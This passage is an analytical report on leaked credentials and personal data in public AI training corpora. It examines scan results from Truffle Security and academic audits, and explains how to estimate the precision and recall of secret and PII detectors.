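Push protection seems to work on the types it covers. Linuxiac reports that leaks of those types fell by about 53% in the 12 months around the change. But GitHub blocks only formats it can recognise with few mistakes, more than 200 types from over 180 providers. Of the live credentials in The Stack v3, 51.8% have a format that GitHub does not block by default.

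This group includes connection strings and private keys, because GitHub treats them as generic patterns that an organisation has to switch on. It also includes Google API keys, which GitHub recognises but deliberately doesn't block. A Maps key that belongs in a web page has the same format as a Gemini key that can run up a bill, so blocking one would also block the other.

The 51.8% does not mean that push protection misses half of all leaks. It is a share of the credentials that still worked in July 2026, and some services automatically revoke the tokens that GitHub reports to them. Linuxiac gives the results for five types:

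| Type | Found | Live | Share live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| npm tokens | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Hugging Face tokens | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub tokens | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL logins | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL logins | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

npm and GitHub can cancel a token themselves. A PostgreSQL login usually has no central issuer, so it works until the database's owner changes the password or shuts the database down. The live count is therefore largely a record of who revokes leaked credentials. An audit that reported only live credentials would find a single npm token in a dataset with more than 100,000.

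The 88% for PostgreSQL is hard to believe as a share of all matches, because tutorials often include connection strings for a database on the reader's own computer. Truffle Security probably excluded databases that did not respond.

### Whether leaks are becoming more common

Truffle Security also divided the number of live credentials from each year by that year's number of files. It found 3.72 per million files for 2014 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025, and concluded that the rate keeps climbing.

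This comparison is skewed because owners of the 2014 credentials had 11 more years to revoke them than owners of the 2025 credentials. The density of live credentials would therefore be lower for 2014 even if developers had leaked at the same rate throughout. GitGuardian found that 64% of credentials from 2022 were still valid in 2026, which implies that owners revoke about 10.6% of the remaining credentials each year. The last column uses that rate for a rough estimate of how many live credentials would remain from each year if all owners had had only as much time to revoke them as those in 2025.

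| Year of the file | Live credentials per million files | Corrected for revocation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 3.72 | 12.7 |
| 2022 | 9.54 | 13.3 |
| 2023 | 11.09 | 13.9 |
| 2025 | 11.62 | 11.6 |

By this estimate, the leak rate hardly changed for a decade, then fell by about a sixth after 2023, which is consistent with a partly effective block. The correction is crude because GitGuardian's credentials came from a different sample and survival varies enormously by credential type. Still, it shows that the raw densities are not evidence of a rising leak rate.

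### The scan of Hugging Face

The other large scan covered many kinds of data on Hugging Face. Ayrey's team tried to copy all of the roughly 815,000 public datasets there and completed about 670,000. The completed datasets held 186.9 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes, 19 times as much data as the December 2024 Common Crawl scan. The 221,303 live credentials were in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of those completed. If the roughly 145,000 datasets that failed were mostly very large, the scan missed a larger share of the text than of the datasets.

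Ayrey published the results in July or August 2026. The post mentions the attack on Hugging Face that the site disclosed in July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), and Truffle Security's blog index, *The Dig*, places the post before one from 19 August.

The Stack v3 yielded more than twice as many live credentials as all these datasets together, although it holds only 114 terabytes. Much of the data on Hugging Face is presumably images, audio and numbers, which rarely contain credentials. The Hugging Face scan also did not cover the full edition of The Stack v3, because Hugging Face keeps it in a storage bucket, separate from its dataset repositories. Ayrey writes that the team has since found a vast number of new keys in such buckets and promises a separate post, but *The Dig* had not listed one by early December 2026. The totals from the two scans cannot simply be added, because older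 datasets on Hugging Face contain code from the same GitHub repositories.

The types of credential that Ayrey describes in detail account for about 39,000, or less than a fifth of the total. They include 11,496 keys for AI services, 8,594 database logins and 8,557 Google service account keys.

Even the database logins vary widely in importance. Of 6,802 MongoDB logins, 6,121 still connected. The median database held only 2.8 MB, and many had names such as "test" that suggest a tutorial or side project. Only 89 were larger than a gigabyte, and the largest held 617.7 GB.

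Ayrey also estimates that thieves could spend at least $920,000 a year of other people's AI budgets. The calculation multiplies 768 OpenAI and Anthropic keys by a default spending limit of $100 a month. The true figure could be lower, because a key can pass verification even if its account has no money.

### How one credential reaches hundreds of datasets

Most of the credentials first leaked in a file or page elsewhere, which a crawler then copied into a large corpus. Other people filtered, translated or repackaged that corpus and published the result as a new dataset. Deduplication does not stop this copying because each developer removes repeats only within their own dataset.

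Ayrey found that 44% of the live credentials were in more than one dataset and 19,380 were in ten or more. Of those 19,380, 99.3% had passed through a corpus of crawled code or web pages. The Stack and its forks contain 51,571 different live credentials, and the Dolma family contains 28,110. Two near-identical uploads of Stack-Edu, the selection of code that Dolma 3 uses, contain the same 19,977 live credentials.

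The Stack-Edu figure helps estimate how many credentials survive text extraction from web pages. If Dolma 3 kept all 19,977 of Stack-Edu's credentials, only about 8,100 of the Dolma family's live credentials could have come solely from other sources, such as web pages, papers and older code. That would be few for billions of web pages and would fit the expectation that extractors remove most keys when they strip out scripts. But nobody has published the overlap between Stack-Edu's credentials and the Dolma family's, so the true number could be considerably higher.

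Copying doesn't inflate the total of 221,303, because Ayrey's team counted each credential once. Adding up the totals for individual datasets would give at least 470,000. The count of 6,003 affected datasets is misleading, though, because one credential can appear in many datasets. A single key for Infura, a service that connects programs to the Ethereum blockchain, was in 1,131 of them, almost a fifth. Some of those datasets may contain no other live credential, so the count could fall by hundreds if the owner revoked that key.

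Results from a partial scan can also give a misleading estimate of the total. In *Hugging Face security analysis*, it4sec reports from a talk by Ayrey that the team had found about 70,000 live credentials after scanning a quarter of the site. At that rate, the full scan would have found 280,000. The final count was about a fifth lower, perhaps because later datasets repeated credentials from earlier ones.

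The number of copies also depends on where the auditor looks. The average credential in The Stack v3 had two copies, while the 64,024 Amazon pairs that Truffle Security verified across many public sources appeared 431,875 times, an average of almost seven times each. Revoking the Infura key would disable every copy of it, as Ayrey's post acknowledges after first saying that revocation "does nothing" about the other 1,130 copies.

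### Keys pasted into chatbots

Someone pasted the Infura key into a conversation with ChatGPT that became part of WildChat, a public chat dataset. From there the key spread to 10,162 places in other datasets. An Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company leaked in a similar way. Someone pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat dataset, and then in about 18 copies.

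Chat logs are a new route for leaks because the usual defences check code repositories instead. Suppose Mara asks a chatbot why her weather script fails and pastes in the whole file, which contains a key. She never uploads anything to GitHub, so push protection has nothing to block and a scan of her repositories finds nothing. The key becomes public when someone else publishes the conversations, perhaps a year later. She may have agreed to this in general terms without remembering that one message held a key.

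So far, few keys seem to leak through chat logs. Ayrey gives no total for them, but the WildCode analysis found only about one distinct user-supplied key for every 2,400 WildChat conversations that contained code. Code repositories leak far more. However, a single leak in a chat log can spread unusually widely, presumably because developers remix conversations when they tune chatbots.

### The exposed identity records

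Ayrey's post also mentions one credential that gave access to 393 GB of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Truffle Security's *Millions of India KYC Records Exposed by a Leaked Database Key* is the promised follow-up. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks and other firms have to make.)

In May 2019, someone uploaded a small project to GitHub with a MongoDB login for an Indian identity-checking company written into the code. The repository had no stars or forks, so probably few people noticed it, but a crawler copied it into The Stack. The login later appeared in at least four datasets on Hugging Face, and it still worked when Truffle Security tested it.

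The follow-up qualifies the 3.7% figure, which comes from a statement by the company's new owner that its platform had verified more than 300 million identities. Truffle Security did not confirm that the database holds all of them. The largest collection it saw has 16.1 million documents, and several documents may concern the same person.

The team opened a few records to find out what they contained and noted the fields, which included unmasked identity numbers and face data. That goes beyond Ayrey's assurance that the team read no stored data, and it is closer to what the German programmer in the Modern Solution case did than to requesting an account name. But the team could not have confirmed that the database held identity records without looking, because testing the login showed only that it worked.

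### Independent evidence

Truffle Security used a scanner it sells to run the three largest scans, which covered Common Crawl, The Stack v3 and Hugging Face. No outside group seems to have repeated any of them.

The WildCode analysis is independent, but it covers only one chat dataset. For code, the nearest equivalent is a sample from the first version of The Stack that BigCode had people label by hand. Hugging Face lists 308 keys and 598 passwords in the sample's roughly 12,200 files. This confirms that the corpus contained credentials before redaction, but it doesn't give a rate for the whole corpus, because BigCode picked 7,100 of the files after *detect-secrets* or a pattern for email or IP addresses flagged something in them. The labels also don't show whether any credential worked.

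An outside team could still check much of the Stack v3 result, since the dataset and the basic version of TruffleHog are public. The number of npm tokens in the files, for instance, should not change from year to year. The count of 543,699 live credentials is harder to confirm because it falls whenever an owner revokes a key.

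## Finding personal data in web text

Programs generate most API keys and tokens, so a detector can look for their format. Some personal data also has a fixed format, but much of it is ordinary language, and no live test can settle the doubtful cases. Suppose Mara writes a blog post that gives her bank account number for donations and her phone number for friends, and mentions that she spent March in hospital with pneumonia. A program can check the account number by arithmetic. It can recognise the phone number by its layout, though many other numbers share that layout. The word "pneumonia" is personal data here only because Mara's name is at the top of the post.

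### Numbers with a check digit

Programs test the last digit of a payment card number with the Luhn check. Starting from the second-to-last digit and moving left, a program doubles every other digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the invented number 52787, the 8 becomes 16 and then 7, and the 2 becomes 4. The total is 5 + 4 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 30, so the number passes.

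The Luhn check was designed to catch typing errors and is a far weaker filter than the checksum in a GitHub token. For any first 15 digits of a card number, exactly one final digit makes the Luhn total a multiple of 10, so one random 16-digit string in ten passes. A billion such strings would yield 100 million false cards. Checking the issuer's prefix reduces that number. Visa numbers start with 4, and Mastercard numbers start with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720, which together cover 20% of all possible numbers. A detector that accepts only these two issuers would still report 20 million false cards.

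Long numbers on the web are not random, which can reduce or increase false matches. Timestamps in microseconds have 16 digits, but they currently begin with 1, so the prefix rule removes them all. If a shop's 16-digit article numbers begin with 4, however, the scanner would mistake about one in ten of them for card numbers. Payment companies also publish dummy card numbers for developers, and these pass every check.

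International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger test. Each starts with a country code and two check digits. The program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Only about one random string in 97 passes, and the program can also reject any number with the wrong length for its country.

India's 12-digit Aadhaar number ends in a check digit. The US Social Security number has no check digit, so almost any nine digits could be one, and a detector has to look for a label beside the number. Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature*, used labels to find every type of number. In 844 million words of Bangla newspaper text, they found 3,544 Aadhaar labels, 3,499 of them followed by enough digits. They also found 30,392 phrases for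 a bank account, but only 2,172 had a number after them. They did not check whether any of the numbers were authentic. Testing the check digit would have exposed about nine in ten invented Aadhaar numbers with very little computation.

### Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses

Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) have a typical layout but no check digit. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted all three in ten corpora that developers were using at the time. They adapted their patterns from *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, by Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), and added rules to remove common false matches. For example, they discarded an apparent phone number if "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" appeared within 50 characters of it.

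The team then read up to 100 matches of each type from each corpus to estimate precision, the share of matches that were correct, and multiplied the number of matches by that share. The table gives the estimated number of correct matches for six of the corpora, with the precision in brackets. C4, OSCAR and mC4-en are web text, and The Stack is code. RedPajama and The Pile mix web text with books, papers and code.

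| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 0.8 million (56%) |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) |
| mC4-en | 201 million (92%) | 4.07 billion (66%) | 97.9 million (44%) |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.3 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| The Pile | 19.9 million (43%) | 38.0 million (65%) | 4.1 million (48%) |
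| The Stack | 4.3 million (53%) | 45.5 million (9%) | 4.5 million (55%) |

The IP pattern performs poorly everywhere because it matches any four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. Software versions often have that form, such as 12.2.1.1 for an Oracle product, and so do the section numbers of legal codes and technical standards. The string alone is not enough to distinguish these from IP addresses, but a nearby word such as "version" often is.

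The phone pattern looks for digits grouped as in North America (three, three, then four) but does not require separators, so any run of ten digits can pass. The false matches included property listings, article numbers and a computer's memory usage in bytes. Timestamps in seconds also pass, because they have had ten digits since 2001. In The Stack, 505 million strings matched the pattern, and about 460 million of them were not phone numbers. It would help to reject numbers that begin with 0 or 1, since North American area codes never do. That rule alone would exclude current timestamps until 2033, but 64% of random ten-digit strings would still pass even if the detector applied the same rule to the next group of three.

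The email pattern works almost perfectly on web text but much worse on code, because programmers put an @ between a package's name and its version. Its precision was lowest in The Pile, where some texts mark citations with an @.

Some of the estimates rest on very little evidence. For S2ORC, a corpus of academic papers, the team read a single match, took the precision to be 100%, and estimated 1.5 million phone numbers. The paper's table of rates per token also seems to have swapped the sizes of three corpora. Dividing the published counts by the published token totals gives about 1,500 phone numbers per million tokens for mC4-en, 225 for OSCAR and 128 for C4. These rates support the team's conclusion that mC4-en contains the most personal data for its size, but OSCAR has more email addresses per million tokens (132, against 74 for mC4-en).

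In the precision estimate, a match counts as correct if it is a real phone number, even if it belongs to a government office. C4 also contains pages from a reverse phone lookup site, which generated a separate page for each number. Elazar and colleagues did not estimate recall, and their phone pattern would miss many numbers in other countries' formats.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) presents patterns and rules for detecting the same three types of personal data. These outperformed the best earlier pattern-based detectors.

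### Counts for newer corpora

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count for FineWeb, Dolma 3 or Common Corpus. A new count would measure something different, because developers now remove much of this data before publication. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, notes that the corpus's developers anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses. These look the same in every language, so they were a sensible choice for a corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages. Names and phone numbers may remain, and people can use a form to request removal of their data.

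The closest thing to a new count is an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*). In the audit's sample, 3.74% of documents contained a placeholder where the developers had removed something, and 0.009% still contained an email address. Across the whole Slovak part, that would be about 990,000 documents with placeholders and 2,400 with an email address.

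The ratio of roughly 400 to 1 makes the email pattern look more thorough than it was. Some placeholders presumably replaced version numbers that looked like IP addresses. And if the auditors searched for remaining addresses with a similar pattern, they would have missed the same ones as the developers, such as those written with "at" and "dot" to deter spammers.

*Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) describes the different tools that developers of other corpora chose. The developers of the first Dolma used only regular expressions, because anything slower would have taken too long. The developers of Common Corpus combined regular expressions with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a language model, but only on particular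 sources such as the PDFs. A count of the personal data left in each corpus would therefore partly reflect which tools its developers had the resources to run.

### Names and trained detectors

Regular expressions cannot reliably find names, because "Rose", "Mark" and "Paris" are also ordinary words or places. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on many sentences in which people have labelled the names. The model learns which words are likely to name a person, a place or an organisation. In "Mark called from Paris", the verb suggests that Mark is a person, and "from" suggests that Paris is a place.

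Presidio combines a named-entity recognition model with regular expressions for structured items like card numbers. Minamoto and colleagues report that a 2023 analysis by Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues found that names made up 97.3% of Presidio's detections in C4 and 96.1% in The Pile. Presidio's total is therefore close to a count of names, and most names in a corpus belong to authors, athletes, politicians and characters in novels.

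Other developers have trained detectors for particular kinds of text. BigCode trained one called StarPII on hand-labelled code files to find names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords in The Stack. In code, a name often follows a copyright notice or an "author" tag, but web text offers fewer such clues.

Errors in training labels limit how well a detector can work. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) examined the English part of ai4privacy, a public dataset for training these detectors. It found 225 tags, many of them redundant, such as two for telephone numbers. It also used simple patterns to find 1,150 labelling failures, more of them for email addresses than for any other type. The dataset's text is also unlike web text. Its 29,908 examples contain 385,284 labelled items, or about 13 each, while only about one document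 in 27 of Slovak FineWeb-2 had a placeholder. A detector trained on text with so much personal data may flag it in web text where there is none.

An audit of scraped web pages suggests that trained models can raise many false alarms when searching for credentials. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) used a trained model and a set of patterns to check about 94,000 examples. It found phone numbers in 5.6% of them, which is plausible for business websites. But the model flagged 8,732 examples, or 9.3%, as containing a password or key, while the patterns for known key formats matched only 52. Truffle Security's scan of the raw crawl found a live credential in about one page in a thousand. Including dead keys and passwords would increase that share but is unlikely to raise it to 9.3%, so most of the model's flags are probably false alarms.

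### Facts that identify only in context

A detector for mentions of people's illnesses or criminal records has to find a fact and a person, then determine whether the fact is about that person. Minamoto and colleagues tried to build a classifier that does this for Japanese web text and is fast enough to run on a whole corpus. Japanese law gives special protection to information such as a person's medical history, disability or criminal record.

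The team started with 2.61 million pages from Common Crawl and used named-entity recognition to pick out the 1.06 million that mentioned a person. Two small language models then searched those pages for sensitive facts, and a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, checked the 2,373 pages on which both agreed and accepted 1,216. To train several classifiers, the team combined the 954 examples in the three largest categories with nine times as many harmless pages.

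The best classifier, built on the language model ModernBERT, scored above 95% on every measure on held-out parts of the training data. The team then ran the classifiers on the rest of the 1.06 million pages, and two people read a sample of the pages each classifier flagged. The table gives the share of those pages that contained a protected fact about an identifiable person, averaged over the two readers.

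| Category | Fast word-count classifier | ModernBERT | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical history | 15% | 35% | 59% |
| Crime | 36% | 54% | 67% |
| Disability | 16% | 50% | 83% |

Nearly all of ModernBERT's errors were on pages that covered the right topic, such as hospitals, trials or disability services, but revealed nothing about a particular person. The classifier had learned to recognise the topic but not the link between a fact and a name, which are often far apart on the page. The fast classifier had learned some associations unrelated to the topic. For example, its most influential words for disability included "car" and "tournament".

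Recall is probably worse. One of the two small models flagged 72,262 pages. The team checked 100 of them and found that 11 were flagged correctly. At that rate, about 7,900 of the flagged pages contain protected facts, and the final set includes at most 15% of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on 11 pages. Still, a classifier trained on the final set learned from the cases that language models most easily agreed on.

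The better models are too slow for a first pass over the full Japanese corpus, which has 184 million pages. ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight GPUs, while the fast classifier would finish in a day on eight CPU cores. About nine in ten of the fast classifier's flags were at least on topic, so the team suggests using it to narrow down the pages and a stronger model to judge those that remain. Credential scanners similarly run a fast keyword search before a slower test. Here, however, the final step is still a model's judgment, and gpt-oss-120b was wrong about 30% of the time.

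### The CommonPool audit

The most thorough hand-checked audit of web data, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), covered images as well as text. It used a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from Common Crawl's 2014 to 2022 archives to train models that handle both images and text. The team ran Presidio on the captions of these 12.8 million samples and on any text inside the images.

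Reading text in images requires optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text. In a test of four OCR programs on 100 hand-transcribed images, the best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the words, and 57% of the words it reported were correct. The others found less than half. A single misread digit usually makes a card number fail the Luhn check, so OCR errors alone would cause a strict detector to miss many real numbers.

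| Type | Samples flagged by caption | Samples flagged by text in the image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical information | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government ID | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial ID | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| IP address | 494 | 22 |

Hong and colleagues do not treat these figures as results, because many of the flagged samples they checked were false positives. Presidio had often labelled random letters and digits as ID numbers or bank accounts. It also misses personal data that fits no pattern. They therefore used it only to choose which samples to read, and counted a sample only after a person had confirmed it. The confirmed cases included credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and a child's birth certificate.

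Their best-known number concerns résumés, which they found by searching the text in images for words such as "curriculum vitae". The search returned 3,770 samples, 3,634 of which still had a downloadable image. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, they had 805. They then searched for each person online and kept the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news item matched the name and at least three other details, such as employer, city and graduation year.

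The sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, so 168 résumés imply about 168,000 in the whole dataset. Allowing for sampling error, the team gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The lower figure is the source of the claim that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 résumés of real people. The true number is probably much higher, because the search could find only documents with the right keywords in legible text, and the last step excluded real people without a public profile. If all 805 plausible résumés were genuine, the total would be about 805,000. These figures count images rather than people, and some people's résumés appeared on several sites.

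The last step is the closest thing to verification that personal data allows. To confirm that a résumé was real, the researchers had to look up the person. Narrowing 3,770 samples to 168 took several rounds of manual work, so nobody could do the same for billions of documents.

Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address, and others mentioned a disability, a criminal record, a passport number or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Some listed the phone numbers of referees, who may not have known that the résumé was online. An auditor who counted only phone numbers and email addresses would record each of these résumés as two or three routine matches.

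### Whether published information is a leak

Many people whose personal data appears in web text put it there themselves. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* describes a typical case, a studio that published its address, booking number, general email address and trainers' names on its own website. A detector correctly flags all four, yet the studio wants strangers to have them. Politicians' names raise the same difficulty, since a model could not learn recent history from a corpus without them. Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 samples that named someone from a list of 48,000 well-known people, and Donald Trump appeared far more often than anyone else.

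Privacy laws in California and Oregon partly support the view that published information is no longer private. They exempt "publicly available" information, including what a person has lawfully made public. But in both states, a company needs a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the information public, and California excludes anything the person shared only with a restricted audience. Hong and colleagues argue that a mass crawl can never meet this standard, because a crawler cannot determine why somebody posted something or for whom.

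I think that argument is too broad. Although a crawler cannot determine intent, a developer can sort pages after the crawl, and a contact page on a studio's own website is a fairly reasonable basis for inferring it. The argument is much stronger for forum posts, image hosts and copied documents, where it is hard to tell from the page who published it. It is also based on the researchers' interpretation of the statutes rather than a court's.

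The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exemption. A politician's name is personal data even on the front page of a newspaper, so a company that trains on it needs a legal basis. The company may well have one, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person, so being personal data does not make the name a leak. The rules are stricter for data about health, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. One of the few exceptions to these stricter rules covers facts that the person has "manifestly made public". It might apply to Mara's own post about her pneumonia but not to a neighbour's post about it, and a detector might not be able to tell the two posts apart.

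Minamoto and colleagues point out that Japanese law also protects personal information that is already public. It does not cover information about people who have died. Acquiring the most sensitive kinds of personal information generally requires consent, with exceptions such as academic research. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator told OpenAI to keep such sensitive information out of its training data, and to delete or properly process any that got in.

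Philosophers and legal scholars have objected to the division between public and private. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a use of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A professor publishes an email address so that students can write. Using a model to give a student that address fits the purpose, but using it to compile the addresses of 50,000 professors for a spammer does not. One example in the CommonPool audit is a news photograph whose caption names a high school student at a queer event. The student agreed to an interview, which is different from agreeing to appear in a training set.

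A related idea is practical obscurity. Somebody's old address, employer and illness may each be on a public page that hardly anyone visits, and the person is safe mainly because nobody has combined them. A crawler collects the pages in one place, where anyone can search them. On this view, the collection itself does harm, even if every page in it was public.

Some language models repeat personal data from their training text. When Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The main objection to treating training as disclosure is that a model may learn what a phone number looks like from a million contact pages and never repeat a particular one. Even then, anyone can search a published corpus directly.

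A string alone is not enough for a verdict under either the law or the contextual account, because both depend on who published it, about whom and for what audience. A corpus record rarely contains more than the text and a web address. Auditors could use the web address to report matches on a business's own contact page separately from matches on forums and image hosts. They could also report email addresses that start with "info" or "sales" separately from those that contain a person's name. Ettinger and colleagues made a similar judgement when they kept conference papers and dropped bank statements.

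Even this approach fails when a file has been copied to another site. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a military document that a social media account in the person's name had uploaded. CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, which had copied it. If the owner had deleted the original, the crawl would still have contained the copy, under the web address of a site the owner may never have used.

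## Estimating how much a scan finds and misses

Besides listing a scanner's matches, an auditor has to state what is being counted, what share of the matches are correct (the precision) and what share of the real cases the list contains (the recall). Truffle Security avoided most false matches in its three large scans by reporting only live credentials, but it doesn't seem to have estimated how many it missed.

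### The unit of the count

Web text can look cleaner or dirtier than code in the published scans, depending on whether repeats of the same credential are counted. Per million documents, Leon reports about half as many distinct live credentials in Common Crawl as Truffle Security found in The Stack v3, but about 55 times as many places where a live credential appeared.

| | Common Crawl, December 2024 | The Stack v3 | Hugging Face datasets |
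|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Different live credentials | 11,908 | 543,699 | 221,303 |
| Pages or files | 2.67 billion | 58.5 billion | 186.9 million |
| Different live credentials per million pages or files | 4.5 | 9.3 | 1,184 |
| Places with a live credential per million pages or files | 1,034 | 18.9 | Not published |
| Different live credentials per terabyte | 30 | 4,800 | 29 |

The web looks worse than code when counting the places where keys appear, because the average key appeared on more than 230 pages of the crawl but in only two places in The Stack v3. The two counts are also not quite comparable, because the web figure counts pages, so one page with 17 Slack webhooks counts once, while the code figure presumably counts every copy of every credential.

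The Hugging Face datasets look about 265 times worse than the crawl per file, but about the same per terabyte. The average file in Ayrey's scan was about 41 MB and may have held thousands of documents, while the average crawled page was 150 KB.

What an audit should count depends on its purpose. The number of distinct credentials matters for account holders, the number of copies matters for what a model might memorise, and the number of affected documents shows how much text a developer would have to clean.

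Even with the same unit, the scans differ in timing and method. Truffle Security tested the web keys within ten weeks of the crawl's release, but tested the code credentials almost a year after the crawl ended. Owners of the code credentials had longer to revoke them, so the table understates how much worse code was when it was crawled. Scanners also change between releases. Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog 3.90.8, but the posts on Common Crawl and Hugging Face don't include a version number.

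The number of credentials a scan finds also depends on which types its detectors cover. A scan of Common Crawl found 311 different live credentials per million domains across 219 types, while Demir and colleagues found 188 across only 14 types.

### Precision from a hand-checked sample

Suppose a scan yields 10,000 matches. The auditor draws 100 at random, reads each in context and judges 80 to be real credentials. The estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples) of

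0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.80 ± 0.08.

The precision is probably between 72% and 88%, so the list probably contains between 7,200 and 8,800 real credentials. To halve the width of the interval, the auditor would have to check 400 matches.

This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If all 100 matches were real, it would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval corrects this and gives 96% to 100%. Elazar and colleagues could learn little from the single phone number they read for S2ORC, because its Wilson interval for precision runs from 21% to 100%.

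The auditor has to draw the sample from the corpus being audited, because precision depends on how common real credentials are among the strings tested. In the test by Rahman and colleagues, where half the strings were real, GPT-4o with several examples had a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.8% of the harmless strings. With the same error rates, its precision would be 72% on the whole of SecretBench, where 15% of the strings are real, and 1.4% on a corpus where only one string in 1,000 was real.

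Artificial test strings can reverse the ranking of scanners. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) compared Gitleaks and TruffleHog with the scanner in GitHub Autopilot, a program Mishra wrote. On 700 harmless lines, many of them invented, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms and the other two raised none. On 292,527 lines from four real projects, Mishra's scanner flagged 10 strings, Gitleaks 61 and TruffleHog 68. Much of that gap came from Mishra's own project, which is full of sample keys that the scanner is set to skip. Without that project, Mishra's scanner flagged 10 strings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

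The people who check the sample also need a written rule for what counts as a credential. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) counts 40 public identifiers among 198 credentials because an attacker needs them to use a stolen password. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) excludes such identifiers from a similar set of 194. A scanner's reports of these identifiers would therefore count as false positives only under the second rule.

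### Recall from planted credentials

Recall is harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of what the scanner missed. One solution is to plant generated credentials in copies of real documents, run the scan and count how many it finds.

Mishra planted 400 credentials, 40 each of ten types. Mishra's scanner found all of them, Gitleaks found 80% and TruffleHog found 60%. However, each scanner found either all 40 strings of a type or none, so the test effectively had ten observations per scanner instead of 400. TruffleHog's confidence interval is 55% to 65% if the strings are treated as independent, but 31% to 83% if each type counts as one observation. Mishra concludes that none of the differences between scanners is statistically significant.

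The text around a key also affected whether the scanners found it. TruffleHog missed Amazon key IDs planted alone but found them when the matching secret part was nearby. When a key was a function argument, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it normally detects, because its patterns did not allow a closing bracket right after the key. They also did not allow a comma, an ampersand or an angle bracket there. In raw HTML, a key in a code sample is often followed directly by a closing tag, which starts with an angle bracket, so that version of Gitleaks could miss many keys in a crawl that it would find in a configuration file.

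An auditor should therefore plant credentials in the kinds of places people leave them. For the weather service Windle, these might include a script, a web address and a sentence in a forum post. If the auditor plants them in raw pages before text extraction, they can also search for the exact strings afterwards and count how many survived.

Windle would reject the planted keys, so this test measures the detector's recall but not mistakes during verification. The test also covers only the kinds of leak that the auditor thought of.

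### Recall from a fully labelled sample

People could instead read a random sample of documents in full and mark every credential before running the scanner. That would catch leaks that nobody thought to plant. But credentials are rare on the web. At the rate in the December 2024 crawl, people would have to read about 97,000 pages to find 100 with a live credential.

Most labelled sets therefore start from strings that software has already picked out, so a credential that the software missed doesn't lower any scanner's score. *AssetHarvester* (2024) notes that SecretBench's developers used TruffleHog and Gitleaks to build it, which probably favours those two scanners. It also traced how data moves through programs and found 86 credentials that SecretBench lacks. That is few compared with SecretBench's 15,084, but they came from only one other method.

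For *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 search the JavaScript of one organisation's web applications for credentials. A human analyst then added 27 credentials the model had missed, or 14% of the final set of 194. The set excludes any credentials that both missed, so the measured recall of every scanner tested on it may be too high.

### Recall from two overlapping scans

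Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works with two scanners. Suppose one finds 600 real credentials, the other finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The first scanner found 300 of the second's 500, so its recall appears to be 60%. If that holds for the whole corpus, the total is

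600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

Together the scanners found 800, leaving an estimated 200 that neither found. The auditor has to remove false matches before calculating the estimate, because they rarely appear on both lists and so inflate it.

The calculation assumes that a credential on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Scanners with similar patterns violate this assumption because they find the same easily detected credentials and miss the same hard ones.

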